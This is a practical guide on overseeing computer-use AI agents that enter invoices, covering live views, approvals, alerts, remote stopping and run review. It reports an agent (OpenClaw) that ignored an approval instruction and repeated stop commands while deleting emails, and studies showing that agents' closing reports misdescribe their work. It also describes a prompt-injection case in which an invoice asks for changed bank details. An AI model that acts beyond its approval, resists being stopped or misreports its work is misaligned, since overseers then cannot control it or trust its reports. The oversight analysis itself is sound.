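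A dedicated machine gives the best protection with the least loss of evidence. If the PC has only the accounting program, a PDF reader and the agent's own account, few unrelated items can appear in the screenshots. The screenshots are also easier for a reviewer to follow. However, the firm has to pay for a second PC, and the images will still contain the suppliers' names, addresses and bank details.

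Closing other applications is easy, but someone has to remember to do it every evening. Cowork helps by letting the user block particular applications, and while Claude works, the command-line version of Claude Code hides applications the user has not approved. Copilot Studio's allow list stops the agent from acting on unlisted websites or in unlisted programs, but the agent can still open them, so their contents can end up in a screenshot. Hiding windows can also make a run harder to review. If a hidden program takes the keyboard focus and the agent's typing goes to the wrong program, the screenshots may not show the cause.

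Masking covers private details in the image, but software is still poor at finding them on a PC screen. Wang and colleagues tested eight models on screenshots in which people had marked the private content. On PC screens, the models correctly judged whether an image contained anything private 63.3% of the time but found only 13.5% of the individual items, compared with 52.9% on Android phones. The test required a close match in both text and position, so a slightly misplaced mask might still have partly covered an item counted as missed. Even so, 13.5% is far too low for a firm to rely on automatic masking alone. Because the accounting form always has the same layout, the firm could instead cover fixed areas, such as the corner where email notifications appear. A reviewer would then miss any error message the accounting program displays there.

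If software masks private details in a screenshot before the model receives it, the provider doesn't receive those details, but the agent works less well. In a test by Wang and colleagues on 970 phone screenshots, black boxes reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy at locating the right place to click from 96.5% to 70.6%. Masking only the stored copy doesn't affect the agent's performance, but the provider has already received the original.

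The type of mask determines what a reviewer can still check. A black box over the supplier field would hide the Harlow error. *CAPED* (2026), a privacy tool for agents on mobile phones, keeps the layout of the screen and replaces names with placeholders such as PERSON_1. If similar software gave each supplier its own placeholder, the bookkeeper would see different placeholders in the PDF and the form, and would know something was wrong without seeing either name.

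Text-only logging removes the most private content, but also the most evidence. The log for 19:51 would still read "Harlow Supplies" and "Done", and the bookkeeper would have to compare the saved entry with the PDF to discover that the supplier was wrong. But the record still wouldn't show that the program had filled in the name from its list, so the firm wouldn't know to change the agent's instructions.

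A firm can also keep the images for a short time and the text for longer. Copilot Studio has a single retention period for the advanced log, so the images and text in it expire together. To keep the text longer, the firm would have to export what it needs or send the run logs to Purview before Dataverse deletes the originals. Its legal duties may affect how long it must keep either. Images kept for a week are useful only if someone reviews the run within that week, and an error such as choosing the wrong supplier may go unnoticed until the right one sends a reminder a month later.

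## Watching the agent's screen while it works

In the log extract for the €1,840 invoice, the agent typed the wrong amount at 19:42:47 and clicked where the Save button normally is at 19:43:02. A person watching the screen would have had fifteen seconds to stop it. A reviewer can use logs and stored screenshots to explain the error the next morning, but the entry is already in the books by then.

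Whether anyone could use those fifteen seconds depends on what the product lets them see. "Real-time monitoring" can mean live video of the desktop or just a line of text showing that the agent is running.

### Four kinds of real-time monitoring

| Kind | What the watcher receives | Could it reveal the wrong amount before the save? | Can the watcher take over the mouse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live view | A continuous picture of the screen | Yes, if the watcher is looking | In some products |
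| Screenshots sent to a phone | Single images, often with questions from the agent | Only if an image arrives in time | No, but the watcher can often send written instructions |
| Event stream | Log entries without a picture | Only if they include the typed text and someone compares it with the invoice | No |
| Status line | A short message such as "Running" | No | No |

A person who takes over the mouse can correct the supplier field and let the agent carry on, whereas stopping the run may leave a half-completed form on the screen. Of the four, only a live view can offer mouse control, because a person has to see the pointer to steer it. Some live views don't offer it. For example, viewers of the shared link in Upstash's *Live view*, a feature for watching a hosted browser, can't click or type.

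Screenshots viewed on a phone don't show every step. If the agent types an amount and clicks Save in a single batch of actions, there may be no screenshot of the amount before it is saved. With Cowork's default settings, an event stream would show only that a tool ran and succeeded. The stream is more useful for spotting a run that has produced no events for ten minutes.

A status line gives the least information. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* describes a status overlay on a locked Mac that reads "Codex is Using Your Mac". A colleague who sees it can tell that the computer is busy, but not which invoice the agent is on or whether the entries are right. A status line can also be out of date, as with the Cowork session that still shows as active two hours after losing contact with the office PC.

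### Copilot Studio's preview is for tests

Copilot Studio's test preview comes close to a live view, but Microsoft does not describe any way to take over the mouse through it. For published agents, Microsoft's monitoring instructions, written before the general release, describe only stored records.

A conversational agent's chat messages are a partial substitute. If the bookkeeper started the invoice run from Microsoft Teams, they could follow it there. They would also need their own valid login for the office PC if user authentication were turned on. The evening run is autonomous, so it has no chat to follow.

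The test preview is still useful before the first real run. The bookkeeper can sit beside the builder and watch the agent enter a few invoices, which can catch problems such as the supplier list filling in the wrong company. But the agent works on the real machine during a test, and anything it saves stays there, so the firm should use a practice company file if the accounting program has one.

The firm could also install its own screen-sharing software on the office PC. It should test this with a dummy invoice first, because some remote desktop programs lock the screen or change its resolution when someone connects, and the agent needs the screen to find buttons.

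Microsoft does not explain why published runs have no live view. In its announcement of new features, it tells customers there is "No need to babysit" unattended runs, but this refers to stored passwords, which mean nobody has to be there to sign in.

### Codex on a phone and on a locked Mac

OpenAI's Codex is mainly a programming agent, but it can also operate ordinary Mac applications. *Work with Codex from anywhere* (OpenAI, 14 May 2026) announced a way to follow that work from a phone. The ChatGPT app shows screenshots, terminal output, test results and approval requests in real time, while the files and logins stay on the Mac.

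According to OpenAI's *Remote connections*, a person can use the phone to start tasks, answer questions, approve actions, send new instructions and review screenshots. The phone also notifies them when Codex finishes or needs attention. The list does not include controlling the mouse remotely. If a screenshot showed "Harlow Supplies Hire" in the supplier field, the bookkeeper could tell Codex that the supplier was wrong, but Codex would have to correct it and might already have saved the entry.

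OpenAI's rationale for the feature is that a quick check-in can keep work moving, prevent rework or supply missing context. In one of its examples, Codex finds two possible approaches during the user's commute and prompts the user to choose one. This works well when the agent detects that it needs input. If it misreads an invoice without detecting the error, it won't alert the bookkeeper, who would have to open the screenshots unprompted to find the mistake.

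Codex can also work while the Mac is locked, if the user has turned on "locked use". When the user starts a task from another device, Codex temporarily unlocks the Mac. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation, Codex covers every display and blocks local use while the desktop is unlocked. If someone touches the keyboard or mouse, Codex locks the Mac again and cannot unlock it automatically until a person has unlocked it by hand.

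The cover protects the accounts from people walking past the desk. Before locked use existed, the Mac had to stay unlocked for remote work, which heise's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* calls insecure. But the cover also prevents a supervisor from watching at the desk. Touching the mouse locks the screen rather than handing over control in the middle of an entry, and the person then has to unlock the Mac to see how far the agent got.

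OpenAI advises users to stay present when Codex handles payment or account settings, and to cancel the task if it starts working in the wrong window. Someone relying on a phone will know to cancel only if a screenshot shows the wrong window in time.

When these features came out, computer use in Codex worked only on Macs and was unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The phone connection also required a Mac.

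### Products that stream a run live

Some products let a person watch real runs and take over. In UiPath's software for automating office work, programs called robots carry out tasks in other applications. While a job is running, an authorised person can open a live stream of the robot's screen in a browser tab and take control with their own mouse and keyboard.

Taking control in UiPath does not pause the job. If the bookkeeper clicked in the supplier field to correct it while the robot was typing the amount, the amount could end up there. Before taking over, a person needs to either stop the robot or know what it will do next.

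Live streaming is off by default, and an administrator has to allow it for each process. Remote control is also off until someone enables it. Watching and taking control have separate permissions, so the firm could let the bookkeeper watch without being able to interfere. The audit log records who opened a stream and when. UiPath does not store the stream in its cloud.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers something similar for browsers that it hosts. AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* describes a live video of the browser in its Bedrock AgentCore service, with controls to take over from the automation and hand control back. Recording is a separate feature that the operator has to set up before the session. With both, the operator could watch a run live and later replay the moment when something went wrong. Like other hosted browsers, though, this one could not do the invoice run.

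### When watching is worth the time

Live viewing is most valuable just before a step that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer. Most accounting programs let users correct invoice entries, so a firm normally has until the payment goes out to fix a mistake. Checking the entries the next morning, before any payment, would prevent the same loss as having someone stay late to watch the agent.

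Even an attentive watcher might miss the wrong amount. The agent opened the PDF at 19:42:07 and typed "1480.00" forty seconds later. The watcher would have to remember €1,840 from the PDF, notice that two digits were swapped, and react before 19:43:02, then do the same for every other invoice that evening. Having their own copy of each PDF open would help, but they would still be checking the data entry at the agent's pace.

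A live view can show events that stored screenshots miss, such as a brief "Duplicate invoice number" message. UiPath would have no recording of the message, so the watcher should write down its text and the time it appeared. UiPath recommends taking control to troubleshoot long-running or blocked jobs. For that purpose, someone can open the stream once a job seems stuck instead of watching the whole run.

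The main drawback of live viewing is the staff time it takes. If the invoice run takes an hour, watching it takes an hour of someone's evening, and the bookkeeper might have been able to type the invoices in that time. An operator with 200 ten-minute runs a day would need more than 33 hours of viewing daily, which is over four people watching full-time.

One person can watch several runs at once, but each picture then gets smaller. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes how 14 people tracked several AI programming agents working in parallel. Ten arranged their screens so they could see every session at a glance. Five of these split the main screen between two to four sessions, which let them catch most changes of status but made fine detail easy to miss. Someone watching four accounting programs on one monitor could probably see that one had stopped, but could easily overlook the difference between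 1480 and 1840.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of 17 software developers, participants rarely watched an agent in real time. Some relied on signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. The study suggests that they rarely watched because they gave their agents small tasks, which finished quickly and left a result they could review. An agent that works on invoices for an evening takes longer, but it also leaves a result that someone can check.

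Streaming also uses a lot of bandwidth. UiPath's *Live streaming and remote control via RealVNC* recommends 3 MB per second for a 1920 × 1080 screen. A stream at that rate would transfer nearly 11 GB in an hour, compared with the 24 MB of stored screenshots assumed earlier for a whole run. Most office connections can handle one stream, but ten would need about 240 megabits per second.

A live view exposes the same private information as a stored screenshot. If nobody records it, the exposure ends with the session, but the operator still has to control who can watch. Upstash's product puts the access token in the web address, so anyone with the link can see the browser tab. Upstash tells customers to treat these links as secrets.

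### What watchers notice and what they miss

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well people supervise an agent on a screen. They built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. For example, one site had a data-sharing box already ticked, and another secretly added an item to the shopping cart.

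Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent of the time, on eight others. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about dark patterns. Participants supervised through a simplified form of Operator's watch mode, which showed a recording of the agent at work that they could pause. Letting it play counted as approving the agent's actions, and skipping ahead counted as objecting.

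Tang and colleagues write that participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they were supervising. Their detailed results show an improvement in only ten tasks. The share of people who avoided the manipulation stayed at 100% in four others and fell in two.

| Manipulation | Avoided it working alone | Avoided it while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Box already ticked | 33.3% | 80.0% |
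| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Extra item in the cart | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Misleading claims about what others chose | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Registration that only seemed compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Only about eleven people did each task in each condition, so each of the two declines could be due to one person. The larger gains are less likely to be due to chance, but watching may not have caused them, because the study compared people who did a task themselves with people who watched an agent do it. An operator deciding whether to pay for supervision needs a comparison between a supervised agent and the same agent working alone.

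In an earlier part of the study, Operator did all 16 tasks alone. It avoided the manipulation in eleven and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Agents have changed a great deal since then, but these results help to explain the later ones. Participants supervising Operator had their five lowest scores in the same five tasks where it had stopped to ask, so they did worst where the decision was left to them. Some of their success in the other eleven may have been due to the agent.

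When asked after each task whether they had noticed any manipulation, participants said "No" 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. With 176 tasks in each condition, the difference is about a dozen answers, which at most suggests that people notice less while supervising.

People often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This is how they could avoid more manipulations while noticing fewer. A bookkeeper could likewise stop the invoice agent if it opened the email program, but would have no such cue if it typed the wrong amount, because typing €1,480 looks just like typing the correct figure.

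Tang and colleagues attribute the reduced awareness to attentional tunnelling, in which watchers concentrate on what the agent is doing and stop noticing the rest of the page. Four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent selected. Two inspected only the browser tab it had opened and missed the alternatives in other tabs. Someone watching the invoice run might follow the pointer to the amount field and not see that the supplier above it had changed to Harlow Supplies Hire.

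The divided screen made supervision harder. One panel showed the agent's plan as text and the other showed its actions. Eight participants described switching back and forth and often missing actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made a choice because the display didn't show the reason. Copilot Studio's test screen is also divided into text and picture, although its text includes the agent's reasoning. For an invoice, the watcher also has the PDF to look at. It may be easier to watch only the accounting program and the PDF during the test and read the reasoning afterwards.

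The participants had nothing else to do during their hour-long session and knew that someone was observing them. An employee who watches an agent every evening will probably pay less attention, particularly after weeks without an error.

Researchers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In a flight simulation described in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults steered a target with a joystick and managed fuel tanks by hand while software monitored four gauges. The gauges developed 16 faults in every ten-minute block, and participants had ten seconds to notice and fix each one the software missed. The researchers told them to concentrate on the two manual tasks, but also warned them that the software was not fully reliable and needed supervision.

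For half of the participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels. The participants with changing reliability soon detected more than 80% of the faults the software missed, while those with constant reliability continued to overlook many more. Whether the constant software caught 14 faults or 9 made no significant difference. People seemed to become complacent because the software was predictable, even when it performed poorly.

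*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in total. After about 20 minutes, people whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose software varied in reliability. But when monitoring the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the software's reliability.

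The closest office parallel is a bookkeeper who keeps the live view in a corner of the screen while answering email. The experiments suggest that the bookkeeper could start missing errors within the first half hour. Someone who only watches may do better, but would spend the whole evening watching the run.

The comparison is limited because a pointer that drifts from the middle of a gauge is visibly wrong, whereas a wrong amount looks normal until someone compares it with the PDF. The faults in the simulation also came every minute or so, while an agent may work for several evenings without a mistake. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could be a problem even with software that is 99% reliable, but did not test this.

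The simulation also had a status indicator, a green "OK" light above the gauges, which stayed green when the software missed a fault. In the same way, the office PC would still show a reassuring "Running" message while the agent entered the wrong supplier.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference between visible and hidden errors in an experiment where 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that the automatic checks missed, or visibly failed the checks. Participants easily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when they were highly confident in their judgement. They were reviewing code rather than watching a live desktop, so the results don't show how many wrong invoice entries a watcher would catch.

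Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before the experiment. One described scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked. Another checked the system's work at first but stopped after deciding that it was doing a good job. The invoice firm could expect the same after a few uneventful evenings. If it wants someone to watch, the best time is during the first few runs, for less than 20 minutes at a stretch and with no other work to do. The watcher should check the supplier and the amount against the PDF before each save, which is much easier if the agent pauses for approval first.

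## Supervising a run that nobody is watching

After the first few invoice runs, the bookkeeper will go home before the agent starts. The firm must therefore decide beforehand what the agent may not touch, when it must wait and who hears about a problem. Five measures can partly replace a person watching, and they differ in what happens when nobody responds.

| Measure | What triggers it | If nobody answers |
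|---|---|---|
| Limit on applications and websites | The agent tries to act outside the permitted list | The action fails anyway |
| Required approval | The agent reaches a step that the operator has marked | The step should not go ahead |
| Question to a person | The model judges that it needs help | In Copilot Studio, the run stops at a time limit |
| Alert | A log entry matches a rule | The run continues |
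| Remote stop | A person decides to end the run | The run continues |

### What a slow response costs

If an agent doesn't pause, it keeps working while a warning sits unread. The number of extra actions is the delay divided by the time per action. For an agent that acts every 5 seconds, the sums are:

| Response | Delay | Extra actions |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replies to an email while the agent keeps working | 10 minutes | 600 ÷ 5 = 120 |
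| A live watcher reacts | 10 seconds | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 |
| The step itself waits for approval | Any length | 0 |

If each invoice takes twelve actions, 120 actions produce ten more entries. Most may be correct, but if the agent has opened the wrong company's books, all ten will be in the wrong place. Even two actions can be too many, because the agent needed only two to type "1480.00" and click Save.

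The number of actions doesn't measure the damage. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that one click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. A typed command can do the work of many clicks, so a mistake in it can do correspondingly more harm.

Waiting for approval prevents the extra actions but delays the run. If the agent waited ten minutes for approval of each of 40 invoices, the evening's work would take nearly seven hours longer. Such pauses are therefore practical only at a few steps, or when someone is ready to answer quickly.

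### Limits on applications and websites

Copilot Studio's computer use tool can operate any website or application unless a builder restricts it to an allow list. In Microsoft's example, the list contains only the Edge browser and microsoft.com. The agent can still open Bing from Edge's search bar, but any attempt to use the page fails.

The firm can set a stricter limit in Windows itself. Microsoft recommends installing only the programs the task needs and using Application Control, a Windows feature, to block any other programs from running.

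Cowork instead uses a list of forbidden applications and automatically denies any request to use them. It also blocks some sensitive categories by default, such as trading platforms. For other applications, Claude has to ask the user first. If it asks at 19:40, after the bookkeeper has left, it can't work in the accounting program until someone approves. A trial run after office hours would show whether the evening task triggers such a prompt.

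These limits apply to where the agent clicks, but a click can have effects elsewhere. In Anthropic's example, a link in an email program opens Chrome, although the user never gave Claude permission to use it. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening.

An application list would not catch the €1,480 entry, because the agent made it in a program it was supposed to use. If the accounting program allows it, the firm could set the agent's account permissions so that it can add invoices but not change a supplier's bank details or approve a payment. The program would then refuse those steps whatever the agent had read in a PDF, without anyone having to answer a question.

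### Approval before a consequential step

An instruction such as "ask me before saving" works only if the model follows it, whereas a required approval is a setting outside the model that blocks the step until a person agrees.

Microsoft (2026) announced such a setting for Copilot Studio in a roadmap entry of 1 September, which listed it as in development and due that month. The builder switches it on for a particular tool in an agent. When the agent tries to use that tool, it pauses and describes what it intends to do. A person can approve the call, approve the tool for the rest of the session, or deny the call. The pause does not depend on the agent's instructions.

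Requiring approval before a tool call suits a tool that sends an email or makes a payment, where each call takes one consequential action. Computer use is harder to divide up because it is a single tool, and one call may cover the whole job of opening PDFs, filling in forms and saving entries. The approval would then come before the first click, when there is no amount to check. A builder might avoid this with two computer use tools, one to fill in the form and another to save it, and require approval only for the second.

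Microsoft plans to show approval requests in the channel where people use the agent, such as Teams, but an autonomous agent, like the one in the evening run, has no conversation in which to show them. The roadmap entry also doesn't give a time limit for answering, so the firm would need to test what happens to an unanswered request.

The reviewer also needs something to check the request against, such as the original invoice. If the agent has misread the PDF, the description might read "Save Harlow Supplies, €1,480", which looks reasonable to someone who can't see the invoice. After several such requests, the reviewer will be tempted to choose "approve for the session", and the agent will then save every later entry that evening without pausing for approval.

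#### An automatic check instead of a person

Copilot Studio can also have an outside security system check an agent's tool calls. According to Microsoft, before each call Copilot Studio sends that system the user's prompt, the chat history and the tool's input values, and the system allows or blocks the call. If the call is blocked, the agent stops and the user is notified.

The security system has one second to answer. According to Microsoft's announcement of the feature, the agent proceeds if it gets no answer in that time. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the instructions for one such security product, describes a setting for whether Copilot Studio allows or blocks the call after a timeout. An operator who relies on this check should choose "block", because otherwise an outage at the security company would remove the protection without stopping the agent.

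Like the planned approval setting, this check runs before a tool call, not before each click. It could block a run with suspicious instructions before it starts, but it probably would not cover the amount the agent later reads from a PDF.

#### Drafts

The firm can avoid waiting if its accounting program supports draft entries. The agent saves every invoice as a draft, and the bookkeeper posts the drafts to the books the next day. If the bookkeeper is ill, the drafts stay unposted.

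Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* gives an example of the same idea, in which Claude prepares for a client meeting at six in the morning and leaves the follow-up email "drafted but unsent". Anthropic also promises in the announcement that nothing "ships" until the user has approved it, but it's unclear whether saving an invoice entry counts as shipping. Anthropic's help page on computer use is more cautious, saying that Claude is trained to avoid risky operations such as transferring funds or deleting files but may occasionally do them anyway. If possible, the firm should therefore use the accounting program's permissions to limit the agent to drafts.

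### Questions from the agent

Copilot Studio's human supervision feature lets the agent send a request for help to a human reviewer during a run. The builder names one or more reviewers in the tool's settings and sets a time limit for their answers. Removing every name turns the feature off, so a firm that deletes its only reviewer when that person leaves needs to add someone else.

The agent can send a request when a value is missing, when it sees more than one plausible interpretation, or when it wants confirmation. Suppose an invoice has no date. The process would go like this:

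1. The agent pauses at the date field.
2. Copilot Studio sends an Outlook email that names the agent and the tool, states the question and gives the deadline.
3. The reviewer types the date into a box in the email and selects "Submit". For a confirmation, the answer is "Yes" or "No".
4. The agent receives the answer and resumes from the paused step.

The reviewer can also answer in Copilot Studio. A link in the email opens the agent's activity map, where the reviewer selects the computer use action and finds the step marked as waiting. This is better if the question depends on what's on the screen, because the panel includes screenshots. It works only if an administrator has left the advanced activity log on.

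If nobody answers by either route, the run stays paused until the deadline and then stops, leaving the undated invoice and all the invoices after it unentered. A short time limit suits a reviewer who is on call. If the bookkeeper will not see the email until morning, a longer limit could save the run, but the paused agent may keep the PC occupied all night.

The screen may change during the wait. Chen and colleagues warn that even a short delay between checking the screen and acting on it can cause an error. After an hour, the accounting program may have logged the agent out, or a reminder may cover the form. The firm should let a test run wait as long as a real one might, then see whether the agent detects any change before it types.

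#### Requests about suspicious instructions

The agent may also send a request when it suspects prompt injection. Copilot Studio used to stop the run immediately, but by January 2026 Microsoft had changed it to let a reviewer decide whether the warning is genuine. False alarms no longer end a run, but a reviewer can now mistakenly let a real attack continue.

An invoice might contain the line "Our bank details have changed, please update your records." Both honest suppliers and fraudsters write this, and a reviewer who reads the question on a phone at dinner has little basis for a decision. Answering "No" or not replying to the email stops the run, so the firm misses one evening's entries, while a wrong "Yes" could send a payment to a criminal.

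#### Why the request may never come

Microsoft warns that the model's own behaviour triggers these requests and that they may not appear every time a person would want a pause. It tells customers not to rely on them as a "safety fail-safe". Some requests may also be unnecessary, or be for information that the reviewer shouldn't provide.

In its FAQ, Microsoft adds that the feature is not guaranteed to enforce a customer's own rules. A customer could write "ask before entering any amount above €1,000" in the agent's instructions, and the agent might still enter a €1,840 invoice without asking. Microsoft recommends other controls for such cases, including allow lists and accounts with few permissions.

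Like the questions Codex sends to a phone, a request comes only if the agent detects a problem, so an evening without requests is weak evidence that the entries are right.

The wording of the instructions may also affect how often the agent asks for permission. Microsoft suggests that builders add "No need to ask for permission" when telling the agent to submit a form. A firm that copies this wording into the invoice task should not expect a confirmation before each save.

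Microsoft tells reviewers not to include passwords, PINs or card numbers in their answers, because Copilot Studio may store the replies in Dataverse or the Purview audit log, where other authorised people could read them.

### The reviewer who can't see the run

Copilot Studio ties each run and its activity to the person who started it. Microsoft warns that any other reviewer probably won't see the activity and so can't properly check the request. If someone else starts the invoice agent, this applies even to the bookkeeper, who is the obvious reviewer because they know the suppliers.

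For example, the agent might ask, "Two suppliers match this name. Should I select the first?" The bookkeeper would need to see the list on the screen to know which company comes first.

Microsoft has described the restriction in different ways. According to its January 2026 instructions, every named reviewer received the email, but only the person who started the run could see the details. By May, only the maker of the computer use tool received requests and had access to the detailed log. If the tool uses the login of whoever is talking to the agent, the requests go to the person who set up the connection, provided that person is on the reviewer list.

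Under the May rules, the bookkeeper could be on the list and still not receive an email, because the request would go to whoever built the tool. That might be an outside IT consultant who could see the screen but has never heard of Harlow Supplies Hire and so couldn't judge the answer.

The firm could have the bookkeeper create the tool and its connection, with the consultant's help. The bookkeeper would then have both the knowledge and the access, but would also be able to change the agent they are checking. Or the consultant could forward each question with a screenshot, which adds another delay. In either case, the dummy run should include an invoice with a missing date, so that the firm can see who receives the email and what that person can open.

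Cowork sends its questions to the user's phone, which avoids some of this because the user who assigned the task is also responsible for it. But if that user is on holiday, a colleague may not be able to step in.

### Alerts on the event stream

An alert rule looks for a pattern in the log entries and notifies someone when it appears. Unlike a question from the agent, it doesn't depend on the model recognising a problem. The invoice firm could start with these three:

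| Rule | Log field it needs | Errors it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Alert if the agent uses anything except File Explorer, the PDF reader and the accounting program | Application | Every error inside those three programs, including a changed bank account |
| Alert if the agent takes no action for five minutes before the run has ended | Action timestamp | A loop, because the agent is still acting, and wrong entries made at normal speed |
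| Alert if the agent types an amount that matches no invoice total from that day | Typed text | The wrong supplier with the right amount, or the total from another of that day's invoices |

The first rule is cheap and should rarely give a false alarm.

For the second rule, five minutes allows plenty of time for a slow program, since the longest gap in the earlier log extract was 24 seconds. The rule would also trigger while the agent waits for a reviewer's answer, which is a useful reminder if the reviewer hasn't read the email.

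Only the third rule would catch the €1,480 entry. It needs a list of correct totals from a source other than the agent, such as a separate program that reads the PDFs. It also needs the typed text, which may be missing from the logs of both products. Many firms will have to wait until the next morning's check to apply this rule.

An alert also can't arrive before the log record that triggers it. A firm might build its alert rules on the run records that Copilot Studio sends to Purview. But Microsoft says audit records for core services such as Exchange and Teams typically become available 60 to 90 minutes after an event. It says other services may take longer, and it guarantees no particular time. With a delay of 60 to 90 minutes, an hour-long invoice run would be over before the first alert. An agent that acts every 5 seconds takes 720 actions in 60 minutes and 1,080 in 90.

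Cowork's event stream is better suited to quick alerts, but with only metadata from the evening task, the firm could use only the second of the three rules.

Purview also has a ready-made policy for agents. Microsoft's *Insider risk management for risky agents* describes automatic alerts when a Copilot Studio agent's activity exceeds certain thresholds. These alerts may help a large organisation find an agent that behaves very differently from the rest, but one wrong amount among forty ordinary entries is unlikely to trigger them.

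None of these alerts stops the agent, so the firm has to name someone to read them during the run, and that person needs a way to act on them.

### Stopping a run from elsewhere

Copilot Studio's stop button is on the test screen, and Microsoft's instructions for monitoring and supervising runs don't mention an equivalent for published agents. A reviewer can end a run by leaving a request unanswered, but only if the agent has sent one. The firm should therefore find another way to stop the agent, such as shutting down the office PC remotely, before the first unattended run.

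Anthropic says the user can stop Claude at any point. But a person at home first has to learn about the problem, find their phone and open the right session. If this takes 40 seconds, an agent that acts every 5 seconds will take eight more actions.

#### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, could not use her phone to stop an agent that was sorting her email. She had told the agent, the open-source OpenClaw, to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she agreed.

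The agent began deleting messages anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshots of the conversation. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one meant to delete everything from before 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini hosting OpenClaw and, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, shut down its processes.

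Yue attributed the failure to the size of the inbox. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software condenses the earlier part, a step called compaction. Compaction removed her instruction to wait for approval. Ahmed (2026) reported in Fortune, in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, that she had first tested the agent on a small "toy" inbox and called the episode a "rookie mistake". The test had gone well for weeks, but its sessions never grew long enough to cause the failure.

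OpenClaw aborts its task when it receives the single word "stop", but PC Gamer noted that Yue never sent that word on its own. The program apparently treated her longer messages as ordinary conversation. PC Gamer found this odd enough to wonder whether the story was real.

The published accounts all rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and they differ about the damage. A speaker quoted by Ahmed said the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it reportedly attempted to delete emails. The failed attempts to stop the agent are better documented than the number of emails lost.

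#### How a cloud-hosted agent differs

OpenClaw is designed to run on the user's own computer (Krebs on Security, 2026), so Yue could end the run by shutting down the program that controlled it. Switching off the office PC would not end a cloud session, though the session would lose access to the accounting program.

This would usually be enough for the invoice agent, since the books are on that PC, but not for an agent that also has a direct connection to an online service. If Cowork were deleting email through its Gmail connector, closing the desktop app would not cut that connection. The user would have to stop the session itself or revoke its access to Gmail.

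The instruction could be lost in either arrangement. An evening with 60 invoices produces a much longer session than a test with one, so the firm should also test a full-sized batch in a practice company file. During that test, the bookkeeper can try to stop the run from home and count the entries that appear afterwards.

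## Reviewing a finished run

The morning after an unattended run, the bookkeeper finds a short message from the agent, perhaps "All 40 invoices entered", and a record of the run. At twelve actions per invoice, the record lists 480 actions. Reading them all could take longer than typing the invoices would have, so the bookkeeper may be tempted to rely on the message and check the record only if something seems wrong.

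An agent's closing report covers very little of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared programming agents' closing reports with their action logs, using a collection of 5,851 sessions from developers' real projects. A report referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report and asked to reconstruct the types of action in the log recovered about a fifth of them.

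A report doesn't need to describe every click. But a short report doesn't indicate that the run went smoothly, because the reports covered about the same share of the work whether or not a person later had to correct the agent. The further the agents departed from their original plans, the more their reports resembled those plans rather than the work they had done. An agent that planned to enter 40 invoices and skipped one might still report entering 40.

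### What people miss with the full record in front of them

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on how well reviewers find an agent's errors. The agent was Magentic-UI, a research system that mainly works in a web browser.

In the first study, participants had a live view, a text description of each step and the stored screenshots. They ran three tasks at once, so their attention was divided, as it would be in an office.

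| Task | Completed attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant order | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Calculate a family's saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

Participants could correct the agent and try again, so these are errors that got past both the agent and the person.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. The bookkeeper would make the same mistake by accepting "Done" in the log as proof that an entry was in the books.

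The errors in the aquarium task were harder to see. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affected the price. Two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

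Some participants noticed a problem but didn't act on it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway. Another received five of the six tuna recipes and considered that "probably good enough", although the task was to find all six.

### How a reasonable process hides a wrong answer

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave participants finished tasks and asked whether the agent's answer was correct. They prepared three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's main actions, a written answer with citations that opened the relevant screenshots, and a list of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

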